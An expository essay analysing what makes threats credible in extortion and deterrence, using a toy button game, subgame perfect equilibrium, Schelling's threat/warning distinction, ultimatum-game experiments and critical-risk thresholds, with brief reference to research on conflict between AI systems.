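# What makes a threat credible in extortion and conflict

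## Threats and the problem of carrying them out

A threat is a declaration that one party will harm another unless the other does what it demands. Kidnappers, unions, firms in a price war and nuclear-armed states all make threats, and carrying out most of these threats would also hurt the party that made them. Strikers lose their wages. A kidnapper who kills the hostage gets no ransom and faces a murder charge. A threat is *credible*, roughly, when its target has grounds to expect the harm to follow a refusal. Those grounds are hard to identify when the threatener would rather not act after a refusal.

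### The button

Tobias Baumann uses a simple example of a threat in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her 500 dollars, and she tells him that she will press it unless he sends her 1,000 dollars. The demand, *d*, is the 1,000 dollars Bob must give up to comply. The harm, *h*, is the 10,000 dollars he loses if Alice carries out the threat. The cost of follow-through, *k*, is the 500 dollars she loses by carrying it out. Both of them care only about money, and each dollar matters to them as much as the next. For now, neither is vengeful or worried about the police, and they will never deal with each other again.

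Most people would call this extortion, a demand backed by a harm the threatener would not otherwise inflict, though writers disagree about exactly what the word covers.

Baumann's second essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, describes extortion as a game in which Alice first decides whether to make a threat. If she does, Bob pays or refuses. Whichever he does, Alice then decides whether to carry out the threat. If the size of the threat is fixed, the game has five possible endings.

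| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob pays, Alice does not press | 11,000 | 9,000 | +*d* | −*d* |
| Bob pays, Alice presses anyway | 10,500 | 0 | *d* − *k* | −*h* |
| Bob refuses, Alice does not press | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | 9,500 | 0 | −*k* | −*h* |

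The rows "no threat" and "a threat that Bob defies and Alice drops" have identical payoffs, and Baumann's first essay merges them. They are worth separating because Alice makes different choices in each, and outside this simplified setting an empty threat may affect how people treat her afterwards. In the row where Bob pays and suffers anyway, his final balance depends on how the button works. He finishes with nothing if it wipes out whatever he has left, or 1,000 dollars in debt if it always inflicts a loss of 10,000 dollars. Baumann's second essay allows Bob's money to go below zero.

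Now suppose that Bob has refused. Pressing the button would leave Alice with 9,500 dollars instead of 10,000. It would not get her the 1,000 she asked for, since Bob has already said no and would have nothing left to send afterward. The size of *h* does not affect this comparison, so a button that destroyed ten million dollars of Bob's money would be no more attractive to press. Even a cost of one dollar would be enough to deter her.

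If Bob had paid, Alice would end up with 10,500 dollars if she pressed the button and 11,000 if she didn't, so again she would not press it. Not pressing is in her interest whether or not Bob pays, so his 1,000 dollars buys him nothing. If Bob reasons this way, he refuses and keeps all his money, unless he has misjudged Alice, in which case he loses everything.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) took the distinctive feature of such threats to be that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after it. The threatener may well want to bind itself beforehand, however, because the gain comes from the threat and not from its fulfilment. In one of Schelling's examples, someone who wants a window shut threatens an explosion that would kill both people in the room. The other person has no reason to believe this unless the threatener has found a way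 to give up the choice.

If we assume that Alice would press the button after a refusal, Bob would be choosing between 9,000 dollars and nothing. Alice would have 11,000 if he paid and 9,500 if he refused, so both would prefer that he pay. Bob would be better off making any payment below 10,000 than having the button pressed. Baumann compares this to ordinary bargaining, in which two sides settle on a sum that leaves each better off than no deal. Without the assumption that Alice would press the button, there is nothing to bargain over, because "no deal" just means that everyone keeps their money.

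### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A *game* is a formal description of such a situation. It specifies the players, what each can do, and how much each likes every possible ending (the *payoff*, here counted in dollars). *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a *strategy*, in games that unfold over time, as a complete plan with one choice for every point at which the player might have to decide. Bob has one such point, so he has two strategies, which are to pay if Alice threatens or to refuse. Alice has three points: whether to threaten, whether to press if Bob pays, and whether to press if he refuses. She therefore has eight strategies, including the one she announces to Bob, "threaten, press if he refuses, do not press if he pays".

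A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by being the only one to change strategy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each must decide whether to keep hunting a stag, which takes two people, or hunt a hare, which takes one. If both hunt the stag, neither wants to switch. The same is true if both hunt hares, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one to expect, so something else has to lead the hunters to expect the same one.

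The button game has the same problem. In one equilibrium, Alice threatens Bob and plans to press the button if and only if he refuses, and Bob pays. Neither gains by changing plans, since refusing would leave Bob with nothing instead of 9,000 dollars, and Alice already has 11,000, the most she can get. In another equilibrium, Bob plans to refuse and Alice makes no threat. Bob keeps his full 10,000, and Alice cannot gain by threatening him, because she would then either back down or press the button and lose 500. Each outcome is stable once both players expect it.

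Jesse Clifton finds this pair of equilibria in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. In Clifton's version, Alice chooses whether to commit to the threat, and Bob chooses whether to commit to giving in. The danger is that Alice plays her part in the equilibrium where Bob pays, while Bob plays his in the one where he refuses. She then presses the button, which leaves her with 9,500 and him with nothing. Clifton concedes that this version assumes the threat is credible.

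In the equilibrium where Bob pays, Alice plans to throw away 500 dollars if he refuses. This plan costs her nothing only because he never refuses. Two plans form a Nash equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching, given the other's plan, so a plan can pass this test even if it includes a self-damaging action in a situation that never arises. Subgame perfect equilibrium is a stricter test that examines the choices planned for every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

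### Threats, promises and what a threat is for

Promises have the same problem. Turocy and von Stengel describe an internet provider and a customer considering a contract. Good service costs the provider more than bad service, and the contract cannot specify the quality in a verifiable way. The customer would sign for good service but prefers no contract to bad service. Whatever the customer does, the provider earns more by skimping, so the customer stays away, and both end up worse off than if the customer had bought good service. Even a sincere promise of quality does not solve this, because when the time comes to keep it, the provider does better by breaking it, just as Alice does better by backing down.

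Still, a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, because the target has complied, whereas a successful promise has to be kept, at a loss to the person who made it. Alice loses her 500 dollars only if Bob doesn't comply and she then carries out her threat.

Threats and promises often come as a pair. In one of Schelling's games, the target would get 5 if left alone. A threat can cut that to 1 if the target defies it. But if the target complies, the threatener's best move leaves the target with 0, so the target does better to defy and the threat fails. Once the threatener adds a promise that compliance will bring 4, the target gives in. In another of Schelling's examples, a gunman with six bullets holds up twenty men. They can overwhelm him if they are ready to lose six men. A believable threat to do so could end the holdup without a shot, provided that he also believes their promise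 to spare his life afterwards. Schelling tried several ways of defining the difference between a threat and a promise, among them that a promise is a commitment the other side can choose to enforce or release. He ended by treating them as aspects of one tactic, in which a party ties its own later conduct to what the other party does.

Threats also differ in purpose. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a later book on military power, Schelling distinguishes *deterrence*, which is meant to keep someone from starting something, from *compellence*, his own word for threats meant to make someone act. A driver who parks across a road can deter an approaching driver by staying there, because the approaching driver must then decide whether to collide. It is harder for the approaching driver to make the parked driver move by threat, because he must reach a speed at which he cannot stop in time,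 early enough for the other to get out of the way.

A threat meant to compel therefore has to specify details that a deterrent threat can usually leave open. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply. It must also specify how much the target has to do. "Go back", for example, doesn't specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear enough. The distinction between the two kinds of threat is less clear when the threatener wants someone to stop an activity already under way, such as a blockade or the holding of prisoners. Schelling thought such demands are much like compellence, because the target must change course.

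Alice's demand is compellent. She wants Bob to move money, so she has to name a sum and a date, and Bob has to wonder whether she will demand more later. Her threat would be a deterrent if Bob could take 1,000 dollars from her and she threatened to press the button if he did. She would then need no deadline, but carrying out the threat would still be a problem, because once Bob had taken the money, pressing the button would cost her another 500 dollars and would not bring back the 1,000.

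Sometimes carrying out a threat would defeat its purpose. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive says nothing. The mate laughs and points out that the captive can't tell them anything if his throat is cut, and that he knows it. The captain puts his knife away and tries something else.

### What counts as a reason to believe

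Clifton defines credibility very broadly, as whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says it will do. This breadth is useful because it covers contracts, peace settlements, threats and a target's vow never to give in to threats. In all of these, somebody depends on a later act that the speaker may by then prefer to avoid. But the definition does not explain what gives an agent reason to believe, and almost everything of interest depends on that.

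Bob might have many reasons for believing Alice. He might have watched her press a similar button on a neighbour, which is evidence of how she has acted in the past. He might know that she has signed a contract to give a third party 2,000 dollars if she backs down, which gives her a present incentive to carry out the threat, or that she is too angry to care about 500 dollars. He might also have no particular evidence and think there is some chance that she means it. Because he stands to lose ten times what she is asking for, a fairly small chance could be enough to make him pay. Even with a definition that counts all of these as reasons, Bob would not know how to weigh them, and Alice would not know which of them to try to supply.

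It is also unclear whether the reason has to be a good one. Schelling retells a passage from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* about a chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists in London. The police know who he is but leave him alone because he carries a flask of nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the detonator. The chemist says he is protected by the police's belief that he would use the explosive, and that the explosive alone would not protect him. Schelling remarks that he may be a fanatic or a faker. He is safe on the street either way as long as the police believe him, but a policeman deciding whether to arrest him wants to know what he would actually do. Calling a threat credible can therefore mean that the target believes it or that the threatener would carry it out. Either can be true without the other, since Alice may be bluffing and still collect her 1,000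 dollars, or she may be serious and not be believed.

States face the same gap between meaning a threat and having others believe it. Schelling wrote in the 1960s that no one seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The American government could say the same words about both places, but people took the defence of California for granted, while a war for France would be a choice that a government might reconsider at the last moment. Soviet leaders could see this as well as the French could.

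Baumann ends his first essay by noting that threats seem more or less believable depending on the payoffs, but he leaves open what that means more precisely. One answer is that a threat is credible if the threatener would want to carry it out once the target has refused. Another is that credibility is the probability the target assigns to the threat being carried out. Other answers rely on commitments that prevent or penalize backing down, on risks that grow in small steps, or on reputation. All of these answers have to account for threateners who may come back for more, targets that refuse on principle, agents that can predict one another, and real cases in which nobody can say for sure what would have happened without the threat.

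## Being willing to act when the target refuses

Game theorists usually call a threat credible if carrying it out would be the threatener's best choice once the target has refused, regardless of how sincere the threatener sounded beforehand. Alice's threat fails this test because carrying it out would leave her 500 dollars worse off than not doing so. The test is also standard in the study of war. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) describes credible threats and promises as the basic building block of theories about the use of force.

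### Solving the button game backwards

The economist Reinhard Selten made the test precise in 1965 with *subgame perfect equilibrium*. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from some point onwards, provided that the player who moves there knows which point play has reached. A set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The button game has four subgames: the whole game, the part that begins with Bob's decision after a threat, Alice's final decision after Bob has paid, and her final decision after he has refused.

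Theorists find such an equilibrium using *backward induction*. They work out what the last player would do at each final decision point, then what the player before would do, knowing this, and so on back to the start.

In the button game, Alice would not press the button whether Bob refused or paid, so Bob refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal when she decides whether to threaten him. She ends with 10,000 dollars whether or not she makes the threat, so she may do either.

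This leaves two equilibria, which differ only in whether Alice makes a threat. If threatening cost her one cent, she would not do it.

The Nash equilibrium in which Bob pays is not subgame perfect. It relies on Alice's plan to press after a refusal. Once Bob refuses, only Alice has a move left, so equilibrium in that subgame requires her to take the larger sum, but pressing gives her the smaller one. In the serialized version of the agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton concludes more generally that rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats of this kind.

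The test does not compare Alice's loss with Bob's, and Schelling thought that comparison irrelevant. If the target believes that the act will follow, he has only his own losses to consider. In Schelling's example, I threaten to blow my brains out over your new suit unless you give me the last slice of toast. He says that you will hand it over or not depending on whether you know I have arranged to have no choice, exactly as if I had threatened to throw my scrambled eggs at you. According to Schelling, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa did compare the losses, and thought a threat plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. Alice's threat meets that condition, since Bob would lose twenty times as much as she would if she pressed the button.

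### Threats and warnings

Some announcements are credible because the speaker would want to carry them out if the target refused. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police would want to do so if the trespasser stayed. If he says that he will shoot, he would probably much rather not do it. In ordinary speech both are threats, but Schelling proposed calling the first a *warning* and keeping "threat" for the second. A warning gives the target true information about what the speaker will want to do. It can benefit both sides, because it may prevent an outcome that neither wants.

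Given these definitions, only warnings can pass the test in a single encounter. Schelling's threatener announces an act that it would prefer not to perform when the time comes, but to pass the test it would have to prefer performing it. So if such a threat works, it must be because of something outside the game.

Schelling says that a threatener who makes a commitment before speaking changes its own incentives, so telling the target about the commitment is in effect a warning. If Alice has signed the contract that costs her 2,000 dollars for backing down, she would rather carry out the threat, and she only has to show Bob the contract. That may still be hard, because even a true statement can be difficult to prove. A householder who would gladly call the police, for example, still has to convince the trespasser that his phone works.

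Passing the test isn't enough to make Bob pay. Suppose Alice gains 200 dollars by pressing the button. She would press it if Bob refused, because she would then have 10,200 dollars instead of 10,000. But she would also press it if he paid, because she would have 11,200 instead of 11,000, so he still has no reason to pay. The trespasser does have a reason to leave, because the householder has no reason to call the police once the trespasser has gone. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, find that a threatener who cannot commit extracts nothing with a threat they would lose by carrying out, and that the success of a threat that is profitable to carry out depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after payment.

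### What the test takes for granted

Bob can solve the game only because he knows what Alice stands to lose. Suppose he can't tell whether he is facing an Alice who would lose 500 dollars by pressing or one who would enjoy it. His decision no longer begins a subgame, because he doesn't know which of two positions he is in. Selten's definition therefore doesn't separately restrict what he does there. For such games theorists use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which players have beliefs about each other, revise them as they watch each other move, and choose what is best given those beliefs. Each of the two Alices still has a definite best choice after a refusal, but Bob can no longer get a plain yes or no from the test because he doesn't know which Alice he is facing.

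Bob also has to be confident that Alice will choose the larger sum, and her threat gives him a reason to doubt this. If making a threat leaves Alice even slightly worse off, she won't make one if she is rational and expects him to refuse. So when Bob receives a threat, he has seen something that shouldn't happen under the theory. He might decide that she made a slip and carry on with the same reasoning. But he might equally decide that she is irrational, or that he was wrong about her payoffs, and then he has no good reason to trust the calculation about her last move.

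Players may also be unable to work out the best choice at every point. Cryptographers face this problem when they design protocols for self-interested parties with limited computing power. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, argue that the natural versions of subgame perfection are too strong for this setting. They propose a weaker requirement, "threat-free Nash equilibrium", which still excludes outcomes that rest on empty threats.

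Finally, the game ends with Alice's decision about the button. If she expected to threaten a hundred more people, it might be worth losing 500 dollars on Bob to make her later threats credible. By backward induction, however, even this reasoning fails when everyone knows how many targets there will be (Selten's *chain-store paradox*).

### People who punish at a loss

Even in a one-time encounter, people often act contrary to the test's prediction. The usual evidence comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Rejecting an offer of one dollar out of ten therefore costs the responder one dollar and the proposer nine. When both players care only about money, the subgame perfect equilibrium is for the proposer to offer as little as possible and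 for the responder to accept.

Clifton cites experiments by Güth and colleagues (1982) and Henrich and colleagues (2006) for the well-known result that people typically refuse unfair splits, and equates such a refusal with carrying out a threat in a single encounter. *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), measures how often people do this at five different prices in a close variant of the ultimatum game.

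In their game the first player can share or grab. In the cheapest version, sharing gives the first player 9 dollars and the second 11, while grabbing gives the first player 19 and leaves the second with 1. After a grab, the second player can accept what is left or punish, in which case both get nothing. Punishing therefore costs the second player 1 dollar in this version, and between 2 and 5 dollars in the others. The 294 participants played twenty rounds, matched with strangers, and the experimenters paid out one round chosen at random. In half the sessions the second player could send the first a message. The table gives the results for the basic form of the game. (A longer form, in which the first player has to choose "grab" twice, gave similar ones.)

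| Cost of punishing | First player shared, no messages | Second player punished a grab, no messages | First player shared, messages allowed | Second player punished a grab, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 68% | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| 2 dollars | 65% | 48% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 dollars | 35% | 38% | 63% | 31% |
| 4 dollars | 14% | 23% | 35% | 24% |
| 5 dollars | 8% | 8% | 25% | 20% |

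If the players had cared only about money and had known this about each other, every figure in the table would be zero. Still, second players punished less often when it cost them more. Without messages, about two thirds punished a grab when it cost them a dollar, and only one in twelve did when it cost five.

Explicit threats also made a difference. In the basic game, first players shared 66% of the time after a message that contained a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. When the first player grabbed anyway, 43% of second players who had threatened to punish did so, compared with 18% of those who had sent another message. Part of that gap may exist because people who already meant to punish had more reason to threaten. But second players also stated in advance how likely they were to punish, and their answers averaged 38% in sessions without messages and 45% in sessions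 with them. That difference can't be explained by who chose to threaten, because the averages include all second players.

I would be cautious about applying these results to Alice, because they are better evidence that a wronged party will retaliate than that an extortionist will. Alice would pay 500 dollars to destroy 10,000, which per dollar of damage is about what second players paid in the cheapest version, where 1 dollar destroyed 19. But the experiment doesn't show whether people remain so willing when the sums are large. The moral position is also different. A second player who punishes is responding to a grab, and leaves both sides with nothing. Alice would be punishing Bob for keeping his own money, and would leave herself with 9,500 dollars and him with none. If people reject low offers out of a sense of fairness, that same sense might well stop her from pressing.

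### Payoffs that include anger

Defenders of the test reasonably reply that these experiments use the wrong payoffs, because they count only money and people want other things as well. Game theorists use *utility* to mean how much a player likes an outcome, all things considered. If a second player would happily give up a dollar to leave a grabber with nothing, then punishing is that player's best choice, and the threat to punish passes the test.

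If we infer what Alice wants from what she does, the definition tells Bob very little, because "she would prefer to press" then means only "she would press". Most game theorists, including the political scientist Zagare, call players rational when they do what they think will further their goals. In *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, Zagare (2013) admits that this notion of rationality is likewise a tautology, though a very useful one. To use the test, Bob needs some evidence of what Alice wants other than her response to this particular refusal.

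Dufwenberg and colleagues try to supply something of the kind with a theory of anger. They define a player's *frustration* as the gap between the money the player was expecting a moment ago and the most that the player can still get. Frustrated players want to hurt the other side, so the theory gives them the utility

own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where θ (theta) measures how strongly a person's frustration turns into a wish to hurt.

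We can apply this formula to Alice. Suppose that she confidently expected Bob to pay. She was expecting to have 11,000 dollars, and after his refusal she can have at most 10,000, so her frustration is 1,000, the size of the demand *d*. If she presses, she has 9,500 dollars and Bob has nothing for her to resent. If she doesn't press, she has 10,000, minus θ × 1,000 × 10,000. She therefore presses if

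θ × *d* × *h* > *k*,

that is, if θ is greater than 0.00005. The harm *h* made no difference to an Alice who cared only about money, but a bigger harm makes pressing more attractive to an angry one.

That threshold is suspiciously low. In the cheapest version of the experiment, the same formula requires a θ of about 0.005, roughly a hundred times as high, before a second player who expected sharing will punish. Taken literally, the theory implies that Alice's threat is more credible than any threat in the laboratory. This is because the formula multiplies two sums of money, so anger grows with the square of the stakes while the cost of acting on it grows only in proportion to them. I doubt anger works like that, so I would not use the formula to compare a 20-dollar game with a 10,000-dollar one.

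The more important result, which does not depend on the numbers, is that Bob paying and Bob refusing can both be equilibria. If Alice never expected Bob to pay, his refusal doesn't frustrate her and she doesn't press. If she did expect him to pay, and θ is high enough, she presses. Bob may therefore pay because he expects her to press, or refuse because he expects her to back down, and in both cases Alice does what she most wants at every point. Dufwenberg and colleagues find the same two equilibria in their own game, using an equilibrium concept that allows payoffs to depend on beliefs. Adding anger to the payoffs thus restores the equilibrium in which Bob pays, which subgame perfection was supposed to remove.

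Alice's words matter again as well. In the standard analysis her announcement is just talk. In the theory of anger, a threat that Bob believes, and that Alice thinks he believes, leads her to expect payment, and this expectation is what makes her angry enough to press if he refuses. The threat can make itself credible. (Other writers treat anger of this kind as a form of commitment.)

But if anger counts as part of Alice's payoff and she would rather press than not, she is giving Bob what Schelling calls a warning. The reply saves the test by reclassifying such cases from threats to warnings, and anything Schelling would call a threat still fails it.

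### Definitions for commitment and deterrence

Another approach is to assume the problem away. *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* (Klein and O'Flaherty, 1993) formalizes some of Schelling's ideas. As Dufwenberg and colleagues describe it, this line of work assumes that the threatener can commit itself, or that others will believe it. Under that assumption, Alice's 500 dollars are no longer an obstacle. This is a reasonable starting point for studying what a believed threat can achieve, but it doesn't help Bob decide whether to believe one.

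Nuclear strategists often described the Cold War as a game of *Chicken*, in which each side would rather give way than fight. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Credibility and deterrence*, argue that a theory of rational states cannot also assume that those states will commit themselves to irrational acts. To explain the peace, such a theory has to treat each government as rational when the other side's threat deters it and as irrational when it makes a threat of its own.

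Their alternative is *perfect deterrence theory*, named after Selten's criterion. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* defines a threat as *credible* if it is rational to carry out, which in practice means that the threatener prefers conflict to giving way. A threat is *capable* if it would hurt the target, so that the target prefers the status quo to having the threat carried out. In the theory, both depend on the players' preferences, which can differ between cases. Alice's threat is capable but not credible by these definitions.

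Zagare shows what the definitions imply in a game with up to three moves. Challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, Defender concedes or resists, and if Defender resists, Challenger backs down or fights. The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Challenger's ranking first.

| Who prefers conflict to giving way | Status quo | Defender concedes | Challenger backs down | Conflict | Result |
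|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (and Challenger also prefers conflict to the status quo) | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Conflict |
| Neither | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Status quo |
| Challenger only | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | Defender concedes |

Backward induction gives the results in the last column. In the top row, Defender's threat is credible but fails to deter Challenger, who would rather fight than accept things as they are. In the middle row, neither side has a credible threat, yet deterrence works. Defender can safely resist because Challenger would then back down, and Challenger foresees this and makes no demand. Zagare concludes that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence.

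I think the middle row shows less than this suggests. Defender's best choice after a demand is to resist, so a threat to *resist* passes Selten's test. But Defender would not want to *fight*, and Zagare's definition of credibility is about fighting. Resisting differs from fighting here only because Challenger has another move after Defender resists. In a simpler game that ends with Defender's response, Zagare finds that a threat must be both capable and credible to deter. So before we ask whether a threat is credible, we have to specify which act is being threatened and whether the target can back down before the worst happens.

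In the button example, we can change Alice's cost and Bob's loss independently. But a nuclear war would be terrible for both sides, so a government that makes war more destructive increases the harm it threatens and, very likely, its own cost of carrying out the threat. Zagare argues that beyond a certain point, extra destructiveness adds nothing to deterrence and may make the threat hard to believe. He therefore favours an arsenal just large enough to deter.

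As evidence, Zagare cites a study by Danilovic (2002) of states that try to protect others from attack. She found that a state's interests in the region predicted the outcome much better than the tough bargaining tactics that Schelling and others recommended. If this is right, it partly answers the complaint about tautology, because outsiders can observe a state's regional interests before a crisis instead of inferring its preferences from what it does during one. However, Zagare is defending his own theory, and he also criticizes this kind of research for looking mainly at cases in which a challenge has already occurred. Those cases exclude threats that deterred any challenge.

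Governments rarely know for certain how their opponents rank the possible outcomes, so each side has to judge how likely it is that the other would prefer to fight. When Zagare and Kilgour allow for this uncertainty, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but there are usually others too, some of which allow for war.

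## Credibility as a probability, and how payoffs bear on it

If Bob can't tell which Alice he is facing, he has to form an estimate, *p*, of how likely she is to press the button if he refuses. On this view, credibility comes in degrees and depends on what the target believes, whatever the threatener intends.

### How much belief is enough

If Bob refuses, he loses *h* with probability *p*, so his expected loss is *p* × *h*. If he pays, he loses *d* for certain. (This assumes that paying ends the matter. Any chance that Alice presses anyway makes paying less attractive.) He therefore does better to pay when

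*p* > *d* / *h*,

which with 1,000 and 10,000 dollars means when *p* is above 0.1. This threshold is the *critical risk*. At *p* = 0.08 refusing costs Bob 800 dollars on average, so he should refuse. At 0.15 it costs him 1,500, so he should pay. Alice can thus collect her money while Bob thinks that she is probably bluffing.

Writers on crises usually trace the critical risk to Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND Corporation analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In a March 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), he described a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He thought that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener. But the threatener only has to make the threat plausible enough that the victim complies, and the critical risk specifies how plausible that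 is. Ellsberg listed four techniques for making a threat plausible enough, ranging from binding oneself to being irrational.

The threshold can be much higher than Bob's. In one of Slantchev's examples, a defender gets 10 if it resists and the challenger backs off, −10 if it concedes, and −15 if resisting leads to war. Conceding leaves it 20 below its best outcome and war leaves it 25 below, so its critical risk is 20/25, or 0.8. It should resist unless it is at least 80% sure that the challenger will fight. When conceding is nearly as bad for the defender as war, a threat works only if the defender has little doubt that the challenger will carry it out.

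A threat can therefore fail because the target doubts it or because the harm is too small relative to the demand. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev likewise argues that the threatener must persuade its opponent that force is likely enough and make fighting unpleasant enough compared with the concessions. He also shows how new information can reverse a choice without changing preferences. A government facing an ultimatum might wait if it thinks the chance of attack is below 50% and strike first if it thinks the chance is higher. If a spy's report raises its estimate from 40% to 60%, it will strike first, although it values peace, war and surrender as before.

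Dollar amounts are a poor guide to the critical risk if each additional dollar lost hurts more than the last. Suppose Bob values money by its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion. Then 10,000 dollars is worth 100 to him, 9,000 is worth about 94.9, and nothing is worth 0. He pays once *p* passes about 0.05, half the earlier threshold. Alice can't work out this threshold from his bank balance. Ellsberg stressed that payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art that can't be reduced to logic.

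Some analysts of nuclear crises went further and predicted that the side with the greater resolve would prevail. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* tests such reasoning in a game of mutually assured destruction whose players lack full information about each other. The game gives the concepts of resolve and critical risk a firmer basis and exposes inconsistencies in earlier models, which were less fully specified.

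### When a threat is worth making

Alice faces a different calculation. Suppose that she is bound to press if Bob refuses, and let *q* be the chance that he pays. She gains *d* with probability *q* and loses *k* otherwise, so making the threat is worthwhile when

*q* > *k* / (*k* + *d*),

that is, when *q* is above 500/1,500, or one third. The harm to Bob does not appear in this formula, just as Alice's cost does not appear in his.

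*p* is Bob's estimate of what Alice will do, and *q* is Alice's estimate of what Bob will do. If Alice knew *p* and Bob's losses, she could work out whether he would pay, and *q* would be either 0 or 1. *q* lies in between only because she is unsure of them.

If nothing binds Alice to press, she can drop the threat after a refusal and lose nothing. In a single encounter, even a tiny chance of payment then makes a bluff worth trying. So the one-third threshold applies only if she would carry out the threat.

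The harm Alice would suffer by carrying out her threat matters because threats sometimes fail. *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* (2023) explains that a threat that was sure to work could be any size, since nobody would have to carry it out. Because error is possible, the threatener has to use the smallest threat that will work.

For example, suppose Alice can choose how much of Bob's money to destroy, and that destroying twenty dollars costs her one. She believes that his *p* is 0.2 however large the threat. If she is right, he will pay 1,000 dollars to avoid any harm above 5,000. If she threatens to destroy slightly more than that, carrying out the threat would cost her about 250 dollars instead of 500, and the *q* she needs falls from one third to about one fifth. A bigger threat would increase her possible loss without making him more likely to pay, unless she is unsure of his *p* and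 wants a margin for error.

### Baumann's three ratios

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares the payoffs using three ratios. The first, *r*₁, is what the threatener can gain divided by what it can lose. For Alice this is *d*/*k* = 1,000/500 = 2. The second, *r*₂, is the target's loss from giving in divided by the further loss it would suffer if the threatener carried out the threat. For Bob this is *d*/(*h* − *d*) = 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. The third, the "threat ratio" *t*, is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener, *h*/*k* = 20. Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if *r*₁ is above 1, *r*₂ is below 1 and *t* is above 1.

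Baumann offers these conditions as heuristics and does not derive them from probabilities. They nevertheless turn out to be the two thresholds in another form. Dividing the top and bottom of *k*/(*k* + *d*) by *k* gives

needed *q* = 1 / (1 + *r*₁),

and rearranging the definition of *r*₂ gives

critical risk = *r*₂ / (1 + *r*₂).

So Baumann's condition on *r*₁ means a threatener bound to act can profit even if the target is slightly more likely to refuse than to pay. His condition on *r*₂ means the target should pay even if it thinks the threat is slightly more likely to be a bluff than not.

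The threat ratio adds no independent information, because

*t* = *h*/*k* = (*d*/*k*) ÷ (*d*/*h*) = *r*₁ / critical risk.

With Alice's numbers this is 2/0.1 = 20. The condition on *t* is also redundant. If *r*₁ is above 1, then *d* is greater than *k*, and if *r*₂ is below 1, then *h* is more than twice *d*. When both hold, *h* is more than twice *k*, so *t* is above 2.

The table applies these formulas to Baumann's variants of the example.

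| Version | Critical risk for Bob | *q* Alice needs if bound to press | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Button costs Alice 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Button costs Alice 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Alice demands only 10 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Alice demands 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Bob is sure to retaliate | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.4 |

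Baumann uses the button that costs Alice all her money to show why *t* matters. He writes that the threat lacks credibility because it would hurt her as much as Bob, though there seems to be no fundamental obstacle to it. But *r*₁ has already dropped to 0.1 in that case. Bob's critical risk is still 0.1, so he needs no more convincing than before, but Alice now needs to be at least 91% sure that he will pay, because a refusal would ruin her.

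The two rows with different demands show a trade-off. Bob should pay 10 dollars even if he thinks there is only one chance in 500 that Alice means it. But Alice would be risking 500 dollars to gain 10, which makes sense only if she is almost certain of success. If she demands 9,000, she needs very little confidence that he will pay, but Bob should refuse unless he is at least 90% sure that she will press.

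The last row comes from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where Baumann also gives Bob a button. Pressing it destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press his button after she presses hers, her cost rises to 2,500 and his loss to 11,000. Baumann notes that this divides *r*₁ by five and cuts *t* from 20 to 4.4. Alice now needs a *q* of 0.71 instead of 0.33. Bob's critical risk falls slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09, because he now loses more if he refuses and she presses her button. The counterthreat thus protects him by discouraging Alice from making her threat, but if she makes it anyway, he has slightly more reason to pay.

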